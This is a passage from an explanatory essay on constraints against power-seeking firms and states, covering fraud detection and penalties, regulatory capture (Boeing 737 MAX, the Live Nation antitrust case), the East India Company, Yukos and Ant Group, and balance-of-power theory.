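*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles on each case to identify who started the events that exposed it. The company itself started them in about 30% of cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

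Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators (such as those for drugs or energy) 13% each. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to catch fraud, exposed fewer, at 10.5% and 7%. Shareholders and their lawyers exposed about 3% each. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, probably because a reporter gains little from exposing a small company.

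Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, whereas the SEC has to search for it among thousands of companies. But of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client lost its business, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

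Rewards can outweigh these losses. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. The difference persisted after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each company, and weak lawsuits were no more common in health care. The evidence comes from only about two dozen employees, but it fits the record of leniency for cartel members, which also rewards insiders who report wrongdoing.

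The law can also change how hard auditors and regulators look for fraud. After the Enron scandal, new rules gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%, while the SEC's rose from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from new legal protections for whistleblowers, which suggests that protection from retaliation is a poor substitute for a reward.

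People outside Enron noticed that something was wrong, but few believed them. The company had falsified its accounts since at least 1997. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing it, rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press later called the whistleblower. The newspaper questioned energy traders' profits in September 2000. When *Fortune* prepared a sceptical article, Enron's chief executive called the reporter unethical, and three executives flew to New York to complain to her editors. Enron did not file for bankruptcy until December 2001.

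FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in 2019, collapsed much faster. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same ownership, use customers' deposits. He spent some of the money on donations that made him one of the largest political donors in the United States. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it planned to sell its holding of that token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

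FTX fell in nine days because its customers could demand their deposits back. Enron's shareholders could only sell to other investors, which lowered the share price but took no cash out of the company. Enron therefore survived until its lenders and trading partners lost confidence. Neither company kept any power, so the constraint held in both cases. Enron's creditors eventually recovered about half of what it owed them. FTX's bankruptcy plan gives most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day it failed, though many would have had more if they had kept their cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried received a 25-year prison sentence in 2024.

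### What a discovered fraud costs

Most of the punishment for false accounts comes from the market. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 585 companies that American authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but a typical company lost 38% of its market value on the days news of its misconduct came out.

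Karpoff and colleagues divided that loss into its causes. About a quarter was the share price falling to what it would have been with honest accounts, and 9% was expected fines and settlements. They attribute the remaining two-thirds, over 7.5 times the legal penalties, to reputation, meaning the future profit a company loses because customers, suppliers and lenders offer it worse terms. For every dollar by which false accounts had inflated its value, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational. However, they calculated the reputational loss by subtracting the other causes from the total, so it also includes anything else that investors learned from the scandal, such as that the managers were incompetent.

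These figures allow a rough test of Becker's condition. A company that loses $4.08 for each dollar of inflated value, with a 33% chance of detection, has an expected loss of about $1.35 per dollar, which should be enough to deter it, though not by much. If the chance of detection is 24%, the low end of the range, the expected loss is $0.98 and the fraud is slightly profitable. The real expected loss is probably lower, because the SEC doesn't pursue every fraud that comes to light and the cases it does pursue may be the worst.

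Misconduct damages a company's reputation mainly when it harms people the company depends on. Karpoff and co-authors found no clear reputational loss when companies broke environmental laws, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. Fines and clean-up costs were large enough to explain most of what shareholders lost. A company that polluted a river may still be a reliable borrower, whereas false accounts give a bank reason to doubt the figures on which it lent.

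The managers who decide to commit fraud do not necessarily share their company's losses. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked 2,206 people whom the authorities named as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs. About 28% faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

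Those penalties were heavy, but they fell on people the authorities had already chosen to pursue. Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, looked at serious cases between 2003 and 2015, including many in which the SEC took no action. They estimated each executive's gains from the misconduct, such as those from bonuses and share sales, and what its discovery cost them in fines, lost pay and falling share values. The average gain was $10 million and the average cost was $26.7 million. Even so, 25.9% of the executives gained more than the discovery cost them, and only 39% lost their jobs when the misconduct was discovered.

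The difference between 93% and 39% is partly because enforcement took more than four years on average, and many executives would have left in that time anyway. Amiram and colleagues also excluded anyone under criminal investigation, which makes misconduct look more profitable than it is. It is more informative to compare the groups within their study: only 2.7% of executives came out ahead when the SEC acted, compared with 32.1% when the company only had to correct its accounts. Exposure alone is therefore not enough to punish many managers. Amiram and colleagues estimate that, at a 25% chance of detection, more than half of the executives would have found the misconduct worth the risk.

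### Convictions and second chances

Andersen's collapse persuaded many American lawyers that a criminal charge can destroy a company. The firm was investigated for destroying documents about Enron, and the Justice Department charged it with obstruction of justice after plea talks failed (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted it in June 2002, and by August it had closed in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005 because, according to the Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far*, the judge's instructions had let the jury convict with almost no proof of guilt.

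Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked what had happened to other companies after a conviction. Courts convicted 51 publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Eleven had merged or sold themselves on favourable terms, and four had failed, none of them because of the conviction.

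Markoff's results show that most convicted companies survive, but prosecutors may have avoided convicting companies that would have failed. Andersen was unusually vulnerable because an auditor depends on its reputation for honesty, its clients can leave at once, and a felony conviction bars it from auditing public companies. Markoff accepts that some companies are at risk, and would reserve gentler treatment for cases where a conviction threatens a company's main business.

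That gentler treatment is usually a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file charges but promise to drop them if the company pays a penalty, improves its internal controls and commits no further crimes for a set period. A non-prosecution agreement does much the same without a court filing. In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG avoided Andersen's fate by accepting one of these agreements. *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, in The New Rambler Review, quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett's description of it as "one of the most intrusive".

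When prosecutors make a deferred or non-prosecution agreement with a firm, they usually do not charge the people responsible. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, counted 497 such agreements with organisations between 2001 and 2018, and prosecutors had also charged individuals in only 134 of those cases (27%). In 2015 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to concentrate on individuals, but Garrett found no noticeable increase in individual charges afterwards.

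The drug company Pfizer, for example, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2002 after a subsidiary paid bribes to promote one of its drugs, according to a 2015 review of Garrett's book *Too Big to Jail* in The New York Review of Books. Pfizer promised to set up a system to catch illegal marketing. Further cases of illegal marketing led to a second agreement in 2004 and to another subsidiary's guilty plea in 2007. In 2009 the authorities found illegal marketing at the parent company too, including bribes to doctors to promote drugs for unapproved uses.

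Pfizer settled that case for $2.3 billion, which analysts thought was a small fraction of the profits from the illegal sales. The government did not prosecute the senior executives who allegedly knew about the scheme. If the analysts were right, the law failed to constrain Pfizer, which kept most of its gains and its position in the industry.

Pfizer is not the only repeat offender. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* lists 38 corporations that faced new federal criminal enforcement after one of these agreements, and 24 of them received at least one more agreement. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study in the *Texas Law Review*, found that repeat offending by public companies was rising. The repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their size.

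It is less clear that convictions would have worked better. *Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* compared companies that pleaded guilty with those that received deferred or non-prosecution agreements. The companies with agreements later committed fewer crimes and accounting offences, but more violations of other regulations. Prosecutors may offer agreements to the companies they expect to behave, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are. Garrett's book argues for keeping the agreements, with closer supervision by judges and independent monitors. According to the review, more compliance training probably won't stop executives from lying when it suits them, and sending a few guilty ones to prison might deter more.

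### Enforcement since 2025

How strictly the law is enforced against companies also depends on who is in government. Garrett compared the last twenty months of the Obama administration with the first twenty of Donald Trump's first term. Total corporate criminal penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, and the number of financial institutions that prosecutors pursued fell from 71 to 17. A few very large cases can change such totals a lot, but the Justice Department had also softened its written policies.

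In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, and in June the Justice Department resumed them under narrower guidelines. In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and put matters right, unless there are aggravating circumstances. In January 2026 the White House announced a new Justice Department division for fraud, aimed mainly at people who cheat government programmes.

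The promise to companies that report themselves resembles leniency for cartels and could uncover more crimes. But a company that acted alone has a reason to come forward only if it expects an employee, a journalist or a regulator to expose it. Because about a third of frauds are detected, many companies will risk staying silent.

Trump has also granted clemency to people convicted of deceiving investors. In March 2025 he pardoned Trevor Milton, founder of the electric-truck maker Nikola, who had been sentenced to four years for lying about the company's technology. At the time, prosecutors were still seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for Nikola's investors. In November 2025 Trump commuted David Gentile's seven-year sentence less than two weeks after it began. Gentile's firm had raised about $1.6 billion from investors with false statements. Trump said in January 2026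 that he had no plans to pardon Bankman-Fried.

Clemency weakens the threat of prison, the one penalty a company cannot bear on its managers' behalf. Executives with friends in government have the most reason to discount that threat. Clemency does not reduce the losses that lenders and customers impose on a fraudulent company.

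## Regulatory capture, and companies that rivalled the state

A company with friends in government may escape punishment after it breaks the law. It gains much more if it can change the law beforehand or win over the people who enforce it. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator or the regulator's rules. Unlike a pardon, which spares one offender, capture lowers h, the yearly loss that constraints impose on power-seekers, for a whole industry for as long as the capture lasts. Courts have trouble correcting it because the firms may be obeying the rules.

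### Why a few firms can beat millions of customers

George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the view, which many economists once held, that governments regulated industries to correct market failures.

The argument starts from the time and money it takes to influence politics. Suppose a rule keeps new firms out of a market and raises prices by $2 a year for each of 100 million customers. Five existing firms share the $200 million, or $40 million each. A firm can spend $5 million a year on lobbyists and campaign donations to keep the rule and still gain $35 million. A customer who spent an afternoon studying the rule would lose time worth more than $2, and one customer's protest would change nothing. Five firms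 can also agree on how to split the cost of a campaign much more easily than 100 million strangers can.

Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as something firms try to buy. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he thought firms wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to entry, rules that hamper substitute products, and fixed prices. Firms prefer entry barriers over subsidies because newcomers can claim a subsidy too. Entry barriers also stop competition from wearing down a dominant firm.

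Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the 1930s, American states where railways carried freight over shorter distances, and so competed more directly with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weights. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But those states may also have been more densely populated. Heavy trucks are more dangerous on crowded roads, so legislators who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

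Events soon contradicted the strongest version of Stigler's theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the federal government removed many barriers to entry in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. Environmental regulation also expanded despite industry opposition. Sam Peltzman, who put the theory into mathematical form in 1976, showed that a regulator who wants political support will usually give consumers something as well. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes his further point that even useful rules can protect large firms. An established drug company can afford required safety tests more easily than a small one, and many small American banks disappeared after new banking rules in 2010.

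### Lobbying, information and jobs

Large American corporations and their associations spend $34 on lobbying for every dollar that unions and public-interest groups spend, according to an estimate that Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022) cite in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*. Spending is a poor measure of influence, because industries often lobby against each other. Jana Fidrmuc and co-authors studied results more directly, using 370 large mergers between 2008 and 2014, and found that buyers that had increased their lobbying shortly before announcing a deal were more likely to get a favourable response from the antitrust authorities.

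Regulators also depend on the industry for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that in a field as complex as finance, even an honest regulator may have to rely on the firms, because few other people understand the products. The resulting rules can look like the result of capture even though nobody has corrupted the regulator. James Kwak describes a related process, "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb the industry's worldview and come to believe that helping it serves the public.

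Officials may also go easy on firms that could later employ them. Lancieri and colleagues traced the careers of the people who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division. Before the mid-1970s, most came from government jobs and then returned to government or gave up antitrust work. Since then, almost two-thirds have gone straight to large companies or law firms that defend them. In the 1960s, a partner at a top law firm earned about twice as much as the head of the FTC. By 2022, a partner earned about ten times as much.

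The prospect of such a job can also make officials work harder, since a government lawyer may attract employers by winning difficult cases. But some evidence points to favouritism. One study that Lancieri and colleagues cite found that patent examiners were more lenient towards law firms that later hired them.

### What would prove capture

Every regulation benefits somebody, so an industry's gain from a regulation is not enough to show capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set three requirements for anyone alleging it. The accuser must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the claim to be wrong. The accuser must also give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly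 caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

Some famous evidence of regulatory capture is weaker than it is often taken to be. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. The letter records one lawyer's prediction and does not show what the commission did, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Historians have also blamed broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to radio stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign of improper pressure, and every major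 interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss caused by the industry's influence. The regulation still does more good than harm when

B − K − C > 0.

Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture weak if the regulation still leaves the public better off than having none, and strong if it leaves the public worse off. Suppose a food-safety rule brings $10 billion in benefits and costs $4 billion, and the industry's influence takes away another $3 billion. Capture is weak here, because abolishing the rule would leave the public $3 billion worse off. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, so they would usually repair a regulator instead of abolishing it. But their distinction measures public welfare, not the industry's power, and an industry could largely control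 a regulator that still did the public some good.

Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, collect evidence that institutions can resist capture. Mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after widely reported disasters. Federal health agencies with their own scientific expertise kept more independence than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. Judges can overturn poorly reasoned decisions, and a firm may struggle to win over several regulators at once. These findings are good evidence that capture is preventable, but they come from a fairly small number of agencies and don't show how often agencies prevent it.

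### The decline of American antitrust enforcement

Between 1955 and 1979, the Justice Department brought at least 221 cases over monopolisation, exclusionary practices and restrictive agreements between firms and their suppliers or distributors. Between 1980 and 1997 it brought 22, a fall from about nine a year to about one. Its cases against America's 500 largest companies fell from 21 a year to 6. Criminal cases rose from 21 a year to 61, as the department turned to price-fixing by smaller firms.

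Lancieri and colleagues looked for a public mandate for weaker enforcement and found none. No president called for it, and few presidential nominees to the agencies and the Supreme Court did. Congress cut the agencies' resources through obscure budget decisions. US GDP per FTC employee rose from $3–4 billion before 1980 to $12 billion by 2013.

The Supreme Court also became less favourable to antitrust enforcement. Lancieri and colleagues classified 262 of its antitrust decisions from 1952 to 2021 and found that most of the justices since the 1990s voted against enforcement in over 70% of their cases. David Souter agreed at his confirmation hearing that the law should protect against concentrated economic power, but he then voted against the smaller company in 18 of 19 cases.

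In December 1980 Stigler and the legal scholar Richard Posner sent Ronald Reagan's transition team a memorandum on how to weaken antitrust enforcement without going to Congress, by choosing the right officials and cutting budgets. Lancieri and colleagues don't claim that the memorandum changed policy, but the changes that followed were mostly made this way.

Lancieri and colleagues conclude that big business was behind the decline in antitrust enforcement. Companies had a motive, because foreign competition was squeezing their profits in the 1970s and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. They also had new means, as corporate political fundraising committees multiplied relative to union ones. In 1974 unions had 2.3 times as many committees as corporations, but by 1985 corporations had 4.4 times as many as unions. Lancieri and colleagues admit, however, that they have no direct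 evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this shows that policy changed greatly but leaves the cause uncertain. Judges may simply have found the Chicago economists persuasive. Rising markups are part of the evidence that business gained, but the rise looks much smaller since Benkard and colleagues restored the missing data. The legal scholar Eleanor Fox accepts much of the argument about corporate capture but disputes that judges and regulators were insincere when they promised to uphold the law.

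Merger reviews allow a sharper test because companies have to report every merger above a certain size, so researchers can see the deals officials approved as well as those they challenged. In *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017) studied mergers between 1998 and 2010. They checked whether each company had its headquarters in the state or district of a member of the House or Senate judiciary committees, which oversee the antitrust agencies.

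Among the mergers most likely to harm competition, a buyer whose senior representation on these committees was one standard deviation higher was 12.1% more likely to get early clearance, and its review was 5.8 days shorter. Takeover targets got easier reviews if they welcomed the deal and harder ones if they opposed it. A politician who was mainly worried about local job losses would have resisted the takeover in either case.

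Two further checks suggest that committee membership caused the difference. Results changed when membership changed for reasons unrelated to the mergers, and seats on other powerful committees had no detectable effect. The published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020), reaches the same general conclusion. The average effect is modest, but the pressure may be much stronger in the few cases that a politician cares about most.

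### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, delegates much of that work to the manufacturers. Boeing had a unit of roughly 1,500 employees who could approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. A good reason to delegate is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

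Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change, and Boeing persuaded them to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

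In an investigation published in September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed concealment by Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request.

That last finding is the best evidence of capture. Boeing's deception of the FAA is evidence against it, since a company has less need to deceive a regulator it already controls. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also lobbied for a law that gave manufacturers a larger role in certification. President Trump signed it three weeks before the first crash, but the FAA had already certified the MAX in 2017, so the law can't explain that decision.

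After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In 2021 Boeing signed a $2.5 billion deferred prosecution agreement, which included a criminal penalty of only $243.6 million. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement, but later made a new one, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, but it returned some of that authority in September 2025. The constraint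 was partial, because Boeing still does much of the work of certifying its own designs.

### Live Nation and the second enforcer

In the MAX case, foreign regulators acted when the American one hesitated. American antitrust law allows something similar, because states can enforce federal monopoly law on their own. In May 2024 the Justice Department, 39 states and the District of Columbia sued Live Nation, the country's largest concert promoter, and its subsidiary Ticketmaster. The trial began in New York in March 2026, and a week later the department settled without requiring Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster.

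Houghton (2026) sets out the terms in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. Live Nation would give up 13 venues, cap Ticketmaster's service fees at 15% at its own amphitheatres, and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. It would also set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. Most of the states thought the deal too weak. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia continued the trial without the department, according to *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* by the law firm Paul Weiss.

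On 15 April the jury found for the states on every claim. It decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolised large amphitheatres and made artists who wanted to play in them use its promotion services. The jury put the overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law triples to $5.16. The states now want Judge Arun Subramanian to order the sale of Ticketmaster after a trial on remedies, which could start in February 2027. Live Nation has asked him to overturn the verdict and plans to appeal if he doesn't.

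The judge must also decide whether the federal settlement serves the public interest. The Justice Department argues that it will free artists and venues much sooner than any remedy the states could win (Law360, *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). This argument is serious because appeals could delay a break-up into 2028, and higher courts might reject a break-up, as one did in the Microsoft case. But the settlement leaves Live Nation with the same reason to favour its own ticketing business. Independent venues and competitors such as AEG and SeatGeek have asked the judge to reject the settlement, arguing that it would strengthen the company's control of live music (Houghton, *NIVA, Rivals Slam Live Nation's DOJ Settlement*).

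News reports have also raised the possibility of political influence. In June 2026 Live Nation disclosed that President Trump had discussed the lawsuit with its chief executive, Michael Rapino, in February. The company said the two men had not discussed the "substantive terms" of a settlement, and the White House declined to comment (Neumeister, *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*, Associated Press, 2026). In August The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had stopped by the settlement talks and asked, "How is this not settled yet?", and that the two sides had a deal by the end of the meeting (quoted in *'Settle It'*, Common Dreams, 2026).

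These reports do not show that Trump chose the terms, and the department might have settled anyway to avoid the risk of losing. But they explain why a bipartisan group of state attorneys general asked the judge for details of the negotiations (Law360, *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal*).

A second enforcer protects against capture only if the same pressure doesn't reach both. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of winning over any one enforcer. If two enforcers decide independently, its chance of winning over both is 9%. If both answer to the same president, the chance may stay close to 30%. The president appoints the leaders of both the Justice Department and the FTC, whereas voters in most states elect their attorney general. The states were therefore harder to stop with one agreement in Washington.

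They also benefited from about two years of work alongside federal lawyers, and might have found it much harder to bring the case alone. States that go further than the federal government don't always win. In June 2019 several of them sued to stop the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint. The Justice Department approved it with conditions a month later, and the states lost their case in February 2020. Nine states rejected the Microsoft settlement, but the judge gave them little more than it had offered. Having more enforcers also means that a firm can face more lawsuits, including some it deserves to win.

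### A company with its own army

Live Nation and Boeing depend on governments to enforce the rules that favour them, but the English East India Company could use force itself. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters allowed it to raise troops, make war and govern territory. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), call such organisations company-states. European rulers wanted trade and territory in places they could not easily reach with their own money and navies, so they gave merchants some of the powers of a government. Investors paid the costs and took the risks.

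In 1757 the East India Company's army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive had conspired with one of the ruler's commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, home to some 20 million people. The Company could now use Indian taxes to pay soldiers, who could help it gain more tax revenue. By 1803 it had about 200,000 troops, roughly twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

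The East India Company had been buying influence in London since the seventeenth century. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had spent heavily on bribes, and Parliament sent its former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London. By the 1760s many members of Parliament owned its shares, and men who had made fortunes in India were buying seats. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which gave ministers a financial interest in its conquests.

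Parliament took firmer control only when the Company ran short of money. A famine in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of the population, perhaps millions, while the Company kept collecting taxes. By 1772 military spending and a banking crisis had brought it close to bankruptcy, and it asked for a loan. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. The Act also required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about the government and revenues of India.

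Ten years later, Charles James Fox proposed putting the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, and George III let the Lords know that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill and the king dismissed the government. The Company's supporters then helped William Pitt win the next election. Pitt's gentler India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control through which ministers supervised the Company's political and military decisions, but the directors kept control of its trade and most of their power to appoint officials.

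The 1784 Act also called plans for conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Over the next 65 years the Company conquered Mysore, much of the Maratha territory and the Punjab. A letter from London could take half a year to arrive, so the Company's governors often acted first and explained later. Ministers also sometimes wanted the conquests.

Other businesses did more to weaken the Company's monopoly. British merchants and manufacturers who wanted to trade with India were organised well enough to press Parliament for access. The Charter Act of 1813 opened the Indian trade to them, except for tea, and left the Company its monopoly on trade with China. The Act of 1833 ended the Company's commercial business but left it governing India on behalf of the Crown. Indian taxpayers paid for its shareholders' guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year. After a large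 rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown in 1858.

Parliament passed the first of these Acts 16 years after Plassey, set up regular supervision after 27 years and ended the Company's rule after 101. Because the Company lost its power so late, the outcome was only a partial success. British merchants gained new markets and the Crown gained an empire. The shareholders did well to the end, and in 1874 the government redeemed their shares at twice their face value. Indians, who had suffered most under the Company, came under another government they had not chosen.

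The other company-states that Phillips and Sharman describe also lost their powers. The Dutch government took over the bankrupt Dutch East India Company in the 1790s, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its vast territory in North America in 1870. In their account, governments had become strong enough to rule distant places directly, and people increasingly thought that private companies should not hold public powers. Parliament could also abolish the English Company's powers without defeating its army, because the Company's directors, shareholders and legal charter were all in Britain.

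### Yukos and Ant Group

Some governments have subdued powerful firms much faster. Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man. He funded opposition parties, and Yukos lobbied effectively against higher oil taxes. Armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003. The authorities then presented Yukos with tax bills of more than $20 billion and auctioned its main production company in December 2004. An unknown firm won the auction, and Rosneft, the state oil company, bought that firm within days. Russia had taken most of Yukos's power in 14 months, and a court ordered the company's liquidation in 2006.

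Yukos had used aggressive schemes to avoid tax, so the government had a legal complaint. But in 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, and awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion. Russia has not paid the award, although the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its last challenge in October 2025.

China acted even faster against Ant Group, which runs the Alipay payment service and had become a huge source of consumer loans. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ten days later, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised at least $34 billion. Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023, and six months later regulators fined it about $1 billion.

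Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant. It arranged a huge number of loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses. Regulators were already preparing stricter rules when Ma spoke. But the authorities had approved the share sale only weeks before they stopped it, and Ant had no realistic way to challenge them in an independent court.

In both cases the constraint held, and both were quicker than any of the American monopoly cases. They were quick because there were no independent courts, which also meant that nobody could check whether the target deserved its treatment. A government with this power can punish a firm for funding the opposition as easily as for endangering the banks, and can leave a harmful but loyal firm alone. It also keeps much of what it seizes. Rosneft became a major producer by acquiring Yukos's largest oilfields,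 and its chairman at the time was Igor Sechin, a close aide to President Putin.

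## The balance of power among states

Russia could dismantle Yukos because firms are subject to governments, but no comparable authority governs Russia, and nobody has made it pay the award to the company's former owners. For most of history, there was also no general rule against states conquering one another. When something did stop a state from dominating its neighbours, it was usually other states.

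Many scholars of international relations have thought that other states are enough to constrain a power-seeking state. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It assumes only that no authority stands above states and that states want to survive. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, it can threaten all of them, and its promises offer little reassurance because its next ruler may not keep them. The others therefore respond. Each can raise taxes, enlarge its army and copy the stronger state's methods, which Waltz called internal balancing, and they can also form alliances, which he called external balancing. The stronger state then faces opponents who together are as strong as it is, so it either holds back or loses.

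A balance of power can form even if no state values it for its own sake, much as competition can lower the price of bread even if no baker wants it to. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz as writing that in international politics "success leads to failure". If so, the yearly loss h that constraints impose on a power-seeking state rises with its power, so constraints are strongest against the most powerful states, where they matter most.

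### Why states fail to balance

Opposing a powerful state costs money and lives, and states that stay at home share in the benefit if others stop it. Let L be what a state would lose under foreign domination, c its cost of joining a coalition, and π the chance that its joining decides the outcome. A state that considers only its own interest joins when

π × L > c.

With L at 100 and c at 15, the state should join only if it sees more than a 15% chance that its army will be decisive. A large kingdom might believe that, but a small one probably wouldn't. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) says defenders of the theory therefore expect strong states and near neighbours to do most of the balancing. But a strong state further away may still leave the fighting to the aggressor's neighbours.

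The aggressor can also offer a state a share of the spoils. If the offer is worth 20, the state now joins the coalition only if its chance of being decisive exceeds 35%. Schweller argues that states often join the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning, for gain and not just from fear. An aggressor can make such offers to one state at a time, and each state that accepts leaves the rest weaker.

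States may also disagree about which state is the main threat, and some may balance against the wrong one, as Rhodes and Pergamum did when they asked Rome for help against Macedon in 201 BC. Rome defeated Macedon within five years, abolished its monarchy in 168 BC and went on to dominate the whole Greek world.

Internal balancing can also fail because the people who would lose from the necessary reforms are often powerful enough to block them. Copying a successful rival may mean taxing nobles who have never paid taxes or giving military commands to able commoners.

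Delay makes all these problems worse. If the leading state has a share s of all military power, and a fraction m of the remaining power joins the coalition, the coalition is stronger only if

m(1 − s) > s, or m > s ÷ (1 − s).

When the leader has a third of all power, the coalition needs more than half of the rest to outweigh it. When the leader has 40%, the coalition needs more than two-thirds of the rest, and once the leader has half, a coalition of all the other states can only equal it. States that wait until they are certain of the threat may therefore be too late to stop it.

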